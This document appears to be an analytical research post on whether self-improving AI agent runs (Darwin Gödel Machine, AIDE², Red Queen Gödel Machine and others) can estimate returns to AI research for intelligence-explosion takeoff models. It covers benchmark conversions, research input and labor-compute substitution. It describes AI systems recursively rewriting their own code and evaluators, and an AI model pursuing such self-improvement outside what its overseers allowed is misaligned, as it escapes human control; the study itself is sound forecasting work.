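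Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improvements compound. They gave evolved hyperagents and the original one 200 iterations each on olympiad grading, this time letting them edit themselves. The evolved group reached 0.640 and the original 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. The large advantage at 50 iterations had mostly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress gets harder at higher scores, which is plausible since a human-designed grader scored 0.670. Another run started from that grader and improved its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. They conclude that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which seems right.

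### A run graded on AI research

The relevant skill for a takeoff model is AI research, and fixing bugs is only part of that. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a Weco AI system that comes closer to measuring this skill. It rewrites an agent that optimizes code, and grades each version on machine learning, heuristic algorithms and the design of agent scaffolds. Every version gets the same dollar budget per task, covering both the model and the experiments, so a higher grade means more research output for the same money.

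In eight days the system tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two of the accepted rewrites came in the first six proposals, and the other five came over the next 79. Repeat runs accepted only two and four rewrites. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat Weco's agent, though an intermediate version did better than the final one on two of them.

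Despite the title, the main run is closer to the fixed-improver comparison than to a feedback loop. Weco's agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every rewrite. Accepted rewrites became the code to edit in the next round, but they never did the editing. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the new agents as the improver, and it continued to find acceptable rewrites. They couldn't tell whether it was better at this than Weco's agent, because the results were noisy and repeated runs were expensive. AIDE² has the most relevant output measure of these systems but no clear result on feedback.

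### Changes to the search method

Other work from 2026 has mostly looked for better ways to run the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit responds to one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its own attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the family tree. The paper tests this method and the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the same model, starting agent and budget of 200 task attempts and 24 edits.

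On 60 Polyglot exercises, the score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent with comparisons and to 77.9 percent without them. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it rose from 68.3 to 78.3 percent with comparisons and to 73.3 percent without them, a difference of only three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do few repeat runs. The Polyglot result still suggests that the return on a run's effort depends heavily on the search method. People designed that method, and the run does not record their work.

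On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than Polyglot, the starting agent scored 16.7 percent. The agent from the Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot run scored 26.7 percent, but the one from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's run scored only 13.3 percent, even though it had gained 27 points on Polyglot. An agent can evidently improve a lot on the benchmark that guides its run without improving in general.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators evolve too. An AI code reviewer grades the agent's work alongside the ordinary tests, and better reviewers replace it during the run. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort solved 68.8 percent of held-out tasks with a standard scaffold. A search with fixed evaluators raised this to 75.0 percent before it stalled. A search with evolving reviewers reached 82.1 percent, close to the 83.0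 percent that the same model achieves at high effort with the standard scaffold.

Evolving evaluators make progress harder to measure, because grades from successive reviewers are not comparable. The system deletes the affected grades whenever it replaces a reviewer. Only the held-out tests record progress consistently, and they cover only the selected agents.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SICA's rise from 17 to 53 percent on SWE-bench next to the results of the Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines. These runs used different models and sets of tasks, and their starting agents scored from 17 to 68 percent, so comparing the systems by their headline scores would be a mistake.

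### What the runs log and what r requires

Estimating r for research done by AI requires measuring software doublings, cumulative research input, and how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. None of these runs records a starting stock, because each begins counting at zero.

| | Output | Input during the run | Effect of better software on further improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed for r** | Doublings of software level | All research, added to the starting stock | Comparable runs with and without feedback |
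| Darwin Gödel Machine | Share of up to 200 tasks solved | 80 iterations, with a cost estimate | Fixed-improver run, with no repeats reported |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Share of 60 or 500 tasks solved | 800 or 8,000 task attempts, CPU-hours | Correlation between an agent's score and its best descendant's |
| Hyperagents | Test scores in four subjects | 80 to 200 iterations, with cost estimates | Fixed-improver runs, five of each, and improvement@50 |
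| AIDE² | Grade on AI research tasks at a fixed budget | 99 proposals over 8 days, dollar budget per task | One inconclusive test of a new agent as improver |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Share of 60 tasks solved | 200 task attempts, 24 edits, tokens, hours | None |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Share of held-out tasks solved | Tokens used in the search | None; the comparison fixes the evaluator instead |

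## How many doublings of capability a benchmark gain represents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent. To calculate r from this gain, a researcher has to decide how many doublings of the software level it represents. Defensible methods give answers from 0.7 to 3.4, and r is proportional to the number chosen.

A benchmark score can't be used directly as A in a takeoff model, because it can't exceed 100 percent. An agent that solves half the tasks can double its score only once, however good it becomes.

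### Four conversions

The simplest method divides one success rate by the other. The score became 2.5 times as high, which is 1.32 doublings.

Another method uses the odds of success, the number of successes per failure. An increase in the success rate from 20 to 50 percent raises the odds from one success per four failures to one per failure, which is a fourfold increase, or two doublings.

The failure rate fell from 80 to 50 percent. Its inverse therefore rose by a factor of 1.6, which is only 0.68 doublings.

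The last method converts scores into task lengths. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures an agent's task time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If each doubling of task length lowers the log odds of success by b, the gain equals 1.39/b doublings. In METR's measurements, b is about 0.6, which gives 2.3 doublings, or tasks about five times as long.

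The table applies the same methods to gains at other points on the scale.

| Doublings of | 20% to 50% | 50% to 80% | 95% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.32 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Odds of success | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Inverse of the failure rate | 0.68 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Task time horizon (b = 0.6) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Dividing the new success rate by the old one makes sense if each solved task is worth the same and failures do no harm. It is the only one of these measures with a ceiling, so it shows almost no progress when success rates are already close to 100%.

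Odds have no ceiling, but they are zero at a score of zero, so any gain from zero counts as infinitely many doublings. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which puts AI models on a scale based on log-odds, avoids this by treating any score below 0.5 percent as 0.5 percent. A rise from 0 to 50 percent is then 7.6 doublings. With a cutoff of 1 percent, it would be 6.6. Several of the hyperagent experiments started from zero, so the arbitrary choice of cutoff would largely determine their results.

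The failure rate is the better measure when one mistake ruins a long project. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps gets through about 100 steps before its first mistake, and one with half that rate gets through about 200. In a July 2026 survey of capability measures, METR describes a version of this measure that counts the "number of nines of reliability". METR also notes that the appropriate scale depends on what the user values.

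### Measuring the slope

The task time horizon comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, and ran AI agents about eight times on each of 170 tasks. For each agent, they then fitted a curve of this form:

log-odds of success = b × log₂(horizon / task length)

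At a fixed task length, going from 20 to 50 percent adds 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) to the left side, so the horizon must double 1.39/b times.

The average b of 0.6 comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). This value can be checked against the original results, where Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks agents completed 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Going from 20 to 50 percent changes the log-odds by as much as going from 50 to 80 percent, so that gain is also worth 2.0 to 2.6 doublings.

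Newer models can have a flatter curve. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent success but only about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 percent. The gap is 3.4 doublings, which implies b = 0.41.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks account for part of this gap. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon rose to just over 2 hours, which shrank the gap to about two doublings. A single slope for all models also predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did, and it gives a gap of 2.4 doublings. So 2.3 doublings seems a reasonable central estimate for METR's own tasks.

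SWE-bench is a different test, and its tasks vary in length. Suppose half take people 15 minutes and half take four hours. If b is 0.6, raising the average score from 20 to 50 percent requires three doublings of the horizon instead of 2.3.

There is also direct evidence against using this conversion for SWE-bench. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' scores on single benchmarks predict their time horizons. For SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the test, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon for every model.

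Errors in estimated task lengths can also distort the number of doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Annotators had estimated how long each SWE-bench fix would take an engineer who knew the code. These estimates were especially low for the easiest tasks, compared with the time METR's contractors needed. Underestimating mainly the easy tasks widens the range of task lengths and so adds doublings, whereas underestimating every task by the same factor would leave the number unchanged.

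### What would make a conversion right

For a takeoff model, the right conversion is the one where doubling the measured quantity lets the same hardware do twice as much research. Nobody has shown this for any of the four conversions, though odds and task time horizon are more practical because they have no upper limit.

The time horizon's doublings seem to come largely from how human completion times are distributed across the tasks, even though measuring it in hours of human work makes it look more meaningful. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, reproduces the steady growth in horizons using only each model's overall accuracy and a constant slope of 0.7. A METR employee replied that other curves also produce exponential growth, because the tasks are spread roughly evenly across doublings of length and scores have risen steadily.

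Small differences in score can therefore become large differences in horizon. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent on METR's tasks and GPT-5 scored 70 percent, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon. Its success rate was only a tenth of a doubling higher. The commenter doubted that a person who solves 75 percent of such tasks is three times as good an engineer as one who solves 65 percent. This seems a fair objection to treating horizon as a measure of research ability.

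Cost is a more direct measure. METR's survey includes the spending an agent needs to reach a fixed score. If a new scaffold reaches the old score for half the money, the same budget pays for twice as much of that work, which is close to what a doubling of A means. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's final agent at low reasoning effort nearly matched the standard scaffold at high effort. The ratio of their costs per task would convert that result into doublings.

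This method fails when the old agent can't reach the new score no matter how much is spent on running it. METR cites evidence that newer models improve mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and less by becoming cheaper on tasks that older models could already do. A cost ratio would miss most of that progress.

### Common scales

A scale that covers many benchmarks avoids relying on a single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with this equation:

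score = σ(slope of the benchmark × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can compare an old model with a new one even if no benchmark covers both.

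The data determine the capabilities except for the scale's zero point and unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. Ho and colleagues fix both the zero point and the unit by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to zero and its slope to one. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* instead sets GPT-4o's capability to zero, so every weaker model has a negative capability.

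On the scale with WinoGrande at zero, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is an increase of 0.73 doublings. Adding one to every number fits the data equally well but changes the increase to 0.49 doublings, so neither figure is a meaningful measure of how many times capability doubled.

Cunningham and colleagues define capability as C = exp(ECI). ECI's arbitrary zero point then doesn't affect ratios of C, because adding a constant to every ECI score multiplies every C by the same factor, which cancels. The size of an ECI point is also arbitrary, and it still affects how many doublings a gain represents. C doubles with every 0.69 points of ECI, so one doubling of training efficiency corresponds to about 6.5 doublings of C. If C doubled every 10 points instead, the same gain in efficiency would correspond to 0.45 doublings.

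In the full model, it makes no difference how many doublings of C a benchmark gain counts as. If the same gain counts as more doublings, each doubling adds proportionally less to research, and the strength of the feedback loop stays the same. But someone who counts doublings of C and compares the resulting r with one, without measuring how C affects research, can get any answer by changing how many doublings the gain counts as.

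A gain on the index can be expressed in doublings by relating the index to something measurable, but the number of doublings depends on the quantity chosen. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to 5.6 doublings of time horizon under the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, and to about 9 doublings of training compute under their average relationship. The three model families behind that average give figures from 7.6 to 12.6.

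The ECI also doesn't suit most self-improvement runs. Ho and colleagues required results on at least four benchmarks for each model, but self-improvement runs usually score an agent on one or two. With a single benchmark, the equation reduces to log-odds divided by that benchmark's slope, which brings back the original problem.

Time horizon measurements also have a practical ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

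A doubling is most natural to define for the training time needed to reach a fixed result, since halving the time doubles efficiency. The 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 is 9.5 doublings. The same conversion applies to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, which is five doublings.

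This unit suits agents that optimize training code, but it can't measure the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes only its scaffold. Doublings on small models may also differ from doublings on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, or 0.6 and 1.3 doublings a year.

### Falling gains on a nearly finished test

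The wrong unit can also make progress look slower than it is. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares spending on AI research with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. El Louadi interprets this as diminishing returns on research effort.

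The yearly gains in percentage points had to fall whatever happened to research, because a test with a score of 60 percent has room for only two more years of 16-point gains. Suppose scores rose from 44 to 60.1 percent in 2021 and from 88.4 to 92 percent in 2025, which is roughly where the best models stood. Measured in odds, the yearly gain fell from 0.94 doublings to 0.59, a much smaller decline than in points. Measured by the inverse of the failure rate, it rose slightly, from 0.49 doublings to 0.54.

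Mistakes in the test lower the ceiling further. If 5 percent of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect model would score about 95 percent. Avoidable errors would then have fallen from 6.6 to 3.0 percent in 2025. That is 1.1 doublings, twice the number of doublings in 2021.

On Ho and colleagues' combined scale, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterward. Their method finds an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contain none, so this is only moderate evidence of a real acceleration. But a separate analysis by Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Returns to research may still have fallen, since spending grew almost fivefold, but we can't tell from MMLU scores whether they did.

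### Wear on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has similar problems. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

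If the roughly 82 flawed problems were impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 84 percent. The rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent would then be 1.7 doublings of the inverse failure rate, instead of 0.4 with a ceiling of 100 percent. A curve may therefore flatten near 80 percent because few solvable problems remain.

But models can exceed this ceiling because they have seen some of the answers. OpenAI tested three models from different companies for this, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

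Memorized answers affect the conversion even if the model is frozen and remembers the same ones throughout a run. If the model solved 10 percent of the tasks from memory both before and after, a rise from 20 to 50 percent overall means its success rate on the remaining tasks rose from 11 to 44 percent. The odds of success on those tasks doubled 2.7 times, while the overall odds doubled twice. Switching to a newer model during the run would be worse, since any additional memorized answers would count as improvement.

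Passing the tests is also a lenient standard. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions written by recent agents. If they rejected half at both the start and end of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, its score would rise from 10 to 25 percent. That is still 1.32 doublings of the success rate, but only 1.6 doublings of the odds and 0.26 doublings of the inverse failure rate.

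## How much research effort a run should be charged with

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench is 1.32 doublings of the success rate, 2 doublings of the odds, or 0.68 doublings of the inverse failure rate. To get r, a researcher divides one of these figures by the number of times total research input doubled during the run. The number of doublings in the run's 80 iterations depends on how much research had gone into the agent before the run began. Nobody has measured that earlier research, and different guesses give values of r from about 0.1 to 14.5.

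### What goes into a run

In takeoff models such as Forethought's, software research has two inputs, labor and experiment compute. The table sorts the Darwin Gödel Machine's inputs into these categories.

| Input | Closest category | In the record of the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals by o1 and edits by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Labor | Yes |
| Benchmark tests | Experiment compute | Yes |
| Human design of the search, tests and instructions | Labor | No |
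| Preliminary runs | Both | No |
| Research behind the language models | Both, in the past | No |
| Work on the starting agent | Labor, in the past | Only the finished code |
| Published designs for coding agents | Both, in the past | No |

Zhang and colleagues report that a run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. It costs $22,000, most of which is spent on testing. Testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, and about 41 of the 80 new agents got that far, so these tests alone cost about $14,000. Longer tests of the best agents and short tests of the broken ones add to the testing bill. That leaves at most about a third of the budget for proposing and writing the changes.

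An iteration therefore combines labor and experiments in varying proportions. A broken agent attempts 10 tasks and a very promising one attempts 200, yet each counts as one iteration. The cost also depends on the benchmark. Sixty Polyglot tasks cost about $5 with o3-mini, a seventieth of the price of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent, so later iterations probably used more resources than earlier ones.

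Counting tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, does not solve the problem, because the count would mix the tokens o1 uses to propose a change, which are labor, with those an agent uses to fix a bug in a test task, which are part of an experiment. Tokens from different models also differ in value. Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labor as K × C^γ, where K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability, and γ measures how much capability matters compared with quantity. With C defined as exp(ECI), they estimate γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, based on older data. A model ten ECI points ahead of another would then do between 4.5 and 20 times as much research with the same computing power.

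The record leaves out the work of the people who built the system. They designed the archive, the rules for choosing parents and the sequence of tests. They set the 40 percent cutoff for longer tests after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs, which are not among the 80 iterations. They also told o1, for example, to keep tools general enough for any code repository and to avoid a type of loop that could leave the agent stuck. The Polyglot instructions add warnings about formatting mistakes in tool definitions. They probably arrived at such specific advice by watching earlier attempts fail.

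### What the run inherits

The language model is the largest input a run inherits from earlier research. Even charging the run for the full cost of training the model would understate the research behind it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90 percent.

The run inherits much less prior work from its starting agent, which consists of a short prompt and two simple tools. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see.

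The models may also have learned from their training data how people build coding agents. OpenHands, the human-designed agent that solved 51 percent of the same 200 tasks, uses the same version of Claude as the Darwin Gödel Machine. If Claude's training data included the code of similar agents, some of the run's improvements came from earlier human research, though nobody knows how many.

### The starting stock

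Let S be the starting stock, measured in iterations' worth of research. The run raises the total from S to S + 80, so research input doubles this many times:

doublings of input = log₂((S + 80) / S)

The run supplies 6.34 doublings if S is 1, exactly one if S is 80, and 0.14 if S is 800. Dividing the doublings of output by these figures gives nine values of r.

| Output measure | Doublings of output | r if S = 1 | r if S = 80 | r if S = 800 |
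|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.32 | 0.21 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Odds of success | 2.00 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 14.5 |
| Inverse of the failure rate | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 4.9 |

The table illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate r. It assumes that every iteration adds the same amount of research, that λ is one, and that a benchmark score measures the software level.

The choice of S changes r by a factor of 46, while the choice of output measure changes it by a factor of three. r is above one if the software level grew by a larger factor than total research did. The success rate grew by a factor of 2.5, so r is above one for any S above 53. The cutoff is 27 for the odds and 133 for the inverse failure rate. At S = 80, r is therefore above one for the success rate and the odds but below one for the inverse failure rate.

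### Which starting stock could be defended

One way to choose S is by cost. The 80 iterations cost $22,000, or $275 each. A programmer could probably write the starting agent in a day or two, so S would be about three iterations' worth. The three output measures then give an r between 0.14 and 0.42.

Counting the labor of the people who built the whole system changes the estimate of r substantially. If the five authors each spent half a year on it, at $100,000 a year, their labor cost $250,000, as much as about 900 iterations, and r is between 5 and 16. But much of this labor went into the search method, which makes later edits more productive without raising the starting agent's score. That work is a cost of the run, but it isn't part of the research that produced an agent scoring 20 percent.

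S and the starting score have to describe the same system. If S includes all published research on coding agents, the starting score should be that of the best published agent, which was 51 percent. The run ended at 50 percent, so by that standard it made no progress and r is about zero. Including the research behind the language model in S while keeping the 20 percent starting score gives an absurd result. If that research cost $1 billion, the run increased the total by about 0.002 percent, and r is above 20,000 on all three output measures.

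A small S therefore fits the 20 percent starting score best, and it implies an r well below one. That is weak evidence about AI research in general, because the starting agent lacked basic features that were easy to add. A small S also leaves out the research effort behind anything Claude had learned about existing agents. If Claude was partly copying known designs, the run progressed faster than original research would have, so even the low estimate of r is too high for such research.

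A researcher could also try to infer S from the shape of the progress curve. If each iteration adds the same amount of research, the law of motion gives this result after n iterations:

A = starting level × (1 + n/S)^(1/β)

A small S means progress slows early. The run reaches half its final number of doublings by iteration 8 if S is 1, by iteration 33 if S is 80, and by iteration 39 if S is 800. A single run could plausibly distinguish an S of 1 from the other two values. Distinguishing 80 from 800 is much harder, because the best score rises in a few irregular jumps.

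In the AIDE² run, where the improver never changed, such an estimate depends heavily on the timing of a single rewrite. Two of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first six proposals and the other five by about the 85th. If each rewrite improved the agent by the same proportion, S is about 4 proposals, but it would be about 26 if only one rewrite had come in the first six.

Erdil and colleagues face the same problem with historical data, which rarely go back to the beginning of a field. They recommend a starting point early enough that later research far exceeds whatever came before it, though they admit it is hard to know how early that is. The equivalent for an agent is to do a very long run and exclude the early iterations from the analysis. Between iterations 800 and 1,600, total research doubles 1.00 times if S is 1, 0.93 times if S is 80, and 0.58 times if S is 800, so the choice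 of S within this range changes r by at most a factor of 1.7. At $275 per iteration, such a run would cost $440,000 on SWE-bench, and the score might stop rising long before the end.

### Whether labor and compute add up

Expressing S in iterations or dollars treats labor and experiments as a single input. Researchers who build takeoff models disagree about whether this is reasonable. Tadepalli models compute only as a way to run AI researchers and leaves its other uses for future work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the Cobb-Douglas formula to combine labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues use three inputs: human labor, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for experiments. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, but found no data on what companies spend on running AI researchers.

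Spending shares are the right weights only if the developer divides the budget optimally. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the testing rules largely determine how much of the budget goes to experiments. Those rules were probably inefficient, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine got a slightly better result with less than half the CPU time, partly by testing agents differently. So a dollar spent on edits and a dollar spent on tests may not have contributed equally.

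If labor can't easily replace experiments, even a correct value of r is of little use for predicting an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace one with the other by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become one percent more expensive relative to compute.

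If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is above one, enough labor can make up for a lack of compute, but if it is below one, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals one. Some papers report ρ instead, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so the ρ of −0.2 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* corresponds to a σ of 0.83.

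Whitfill and Wu derive what each case implies when AI does the research on fixed hardware. In the notation used so far:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − s) × r > 1, where s is compute's share |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A human research team of constant size could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

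### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the price of compute. The compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company probably used. The wages come partly from financial statements and partly from sources such as job postings and Glassdoor, a website where employees report their salaries. The staff numbers include people who don't do research.

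The first model measures experiments by the computing power they use. It gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labor are good substitutes. The second model uses the number of experiments the size of a frontier training run that a company could afford. Its σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

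The two models lead to different interpretations of the same history. In one, the input is computing power, which became much cheaper relative to staff. Companies shifted their spending toward it, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. In the other, the input is experiments the size of a frontier training run. These runs grew so fast that a single experiment became more expensive relative to staff. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

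Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods. The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Version | Total compute | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
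| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Adjusted for reverse causation, using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every case, which is true of the second model but not quite of the first. In the first model, σ falls from above one to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, and the estimate for 2020 onward is less than one standard error above one. So the first model does not reliably show that labor can replace compute.

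The second model has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is not evidence for the model.

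The one-third figure is doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the same company, in the same year, used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. An error would affect σ if the ratio rose or fell over the decade, but not if the ratio was constant, because every observation would then change by the same proportion.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed its result, and doing so changed it completely. They also point out that the data cover only four companies, that most of the variation comes from the growth of training runs over time, and that the models treat all workers as equally skilled. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

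### Varying labor and compute separately

Agent runs could provide evidence that company records can't, because a researcher can change one input and hold the other fixed. Erdil and colleagues propose, as a minimum test of any measure of research input, that progress should depend on it. They found that many plausible measures fail this test in historical data. Most existing agent runs can't be used for this test because each iteration gets similar resources.

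In a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, labor is the number of proposals and edits, and experiment compute is the number of test tasks. One set of runs could increase the number of edits while keeping the total number of tests fixed, and another could do the reverse. If extra edits help only when the number of tests also rises, labor and compute are complements. This must happen eventually, because very few tests per edit aren't enough to distinguish good edits from bad ones, so the useful thing to measure is how soon it happens.

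Estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, would require large changes in the ratio of the two. Suppose they start with equal weight. Doubling labor alone raises research input by a factor of 1.47 if σ is 2.58, 1.41 if σ is 1, and 1.40 if σ is 0.83. These differences are too small to detect with noisy benchmark scores. With a hundredfold increase in labor, the factors are 35, 10 and 6. No company can multiply its research staff by a hundred to estimate σ, but an experiment could vary the ratio that much by ranging from one edit per hundred test tasks to one edit per task.

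In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomize labor, and they note that this would be cheaper with AI labor than with human labor. Agents that optimize training code, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, experiment by doing actual training runs, so studying them would be more informative than studying agents that edit scaffolds.

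Even then, runs at a single model size could not show which of Whitfill and Wu's models is right, because the two disagree about what happens as frontier systems grow. Repeating the experiment with larger AI models would help. If agents need proportionally more compute to make the same progress on an AI model ten times as large, their second model is closer to the truth. If discoveries from small training runs also work in large ones, compute is less of a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing this, but note that a test at frontier scale requires enough computing power for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

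## Why gains flatten within a run and what changes with a new model

The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and used the same language models throughout. The feedback loop in a takeoff model is slower because each round requires training a new model. AI systems improve training methods, developers use them to train a better model, and that model does the next round of research. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

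A self-improvement run therefore takes place within a single model generation. If its score stops rising, the model may have made every improvement it can find, so the plateau is weak evidence about what its successor could find. A steep rise at the start is equally weak evidence, because an agent usually finds the easiest improvements first. The r in a takeoff model depends on how much one generation's discoveries improve the next, which a run with a frozen model doesn't measure.

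### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares improving an algorithm to picking apples. A robot picks faster than a person but reaches only the low branches, while a person can reach the whole tree. Once the robot has cleared the low branches, running it for longer achieves almost nothing.

The model assumes a fixed set of possible improvements. People can find all of them, and the agent can find a share h, which is its reach. Spending on people is x_H and spending on the agent is x_A. The rates r_H and r_A describe how quickly each finds the improvements within reach, and have nothing to do with returns to research effort. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is:

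remaining = h·e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−h)·e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers improvements that both people and the agent can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. The terms are exponential because each unit of spending yields a constant proportion of the improvements that can still be found.

Suppose the agent can reach half of the improvements (h = 0.5) and searches ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 10, r_H = 1). At first, a dollar spent on the agent finds five times as many improvements as a dollar spent on people. This advantage shrinks as the agent uses up its half. The best plan is to spend on the agent until an extra dollar finds equally many improvements either way, and then to switch to people. The switch comes at:

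x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[h(r_A − r_H) / ((1−h) r_H)] = ln(9)/10 = 0.22

After spending 0.22 units, the agent has left 56 percent of the improvements unfound. People working alone would have needed to spend 0.59 units to get that far, so the agent is much cheaper up to that point. Doubling its budget to 0.44 units only reduces the unfound share to 51 percent, and people could have made that additional progress for 0.09 units. The agent can't get below 50 percent on any budget, and people working alone overtake it at about 0.69 units.

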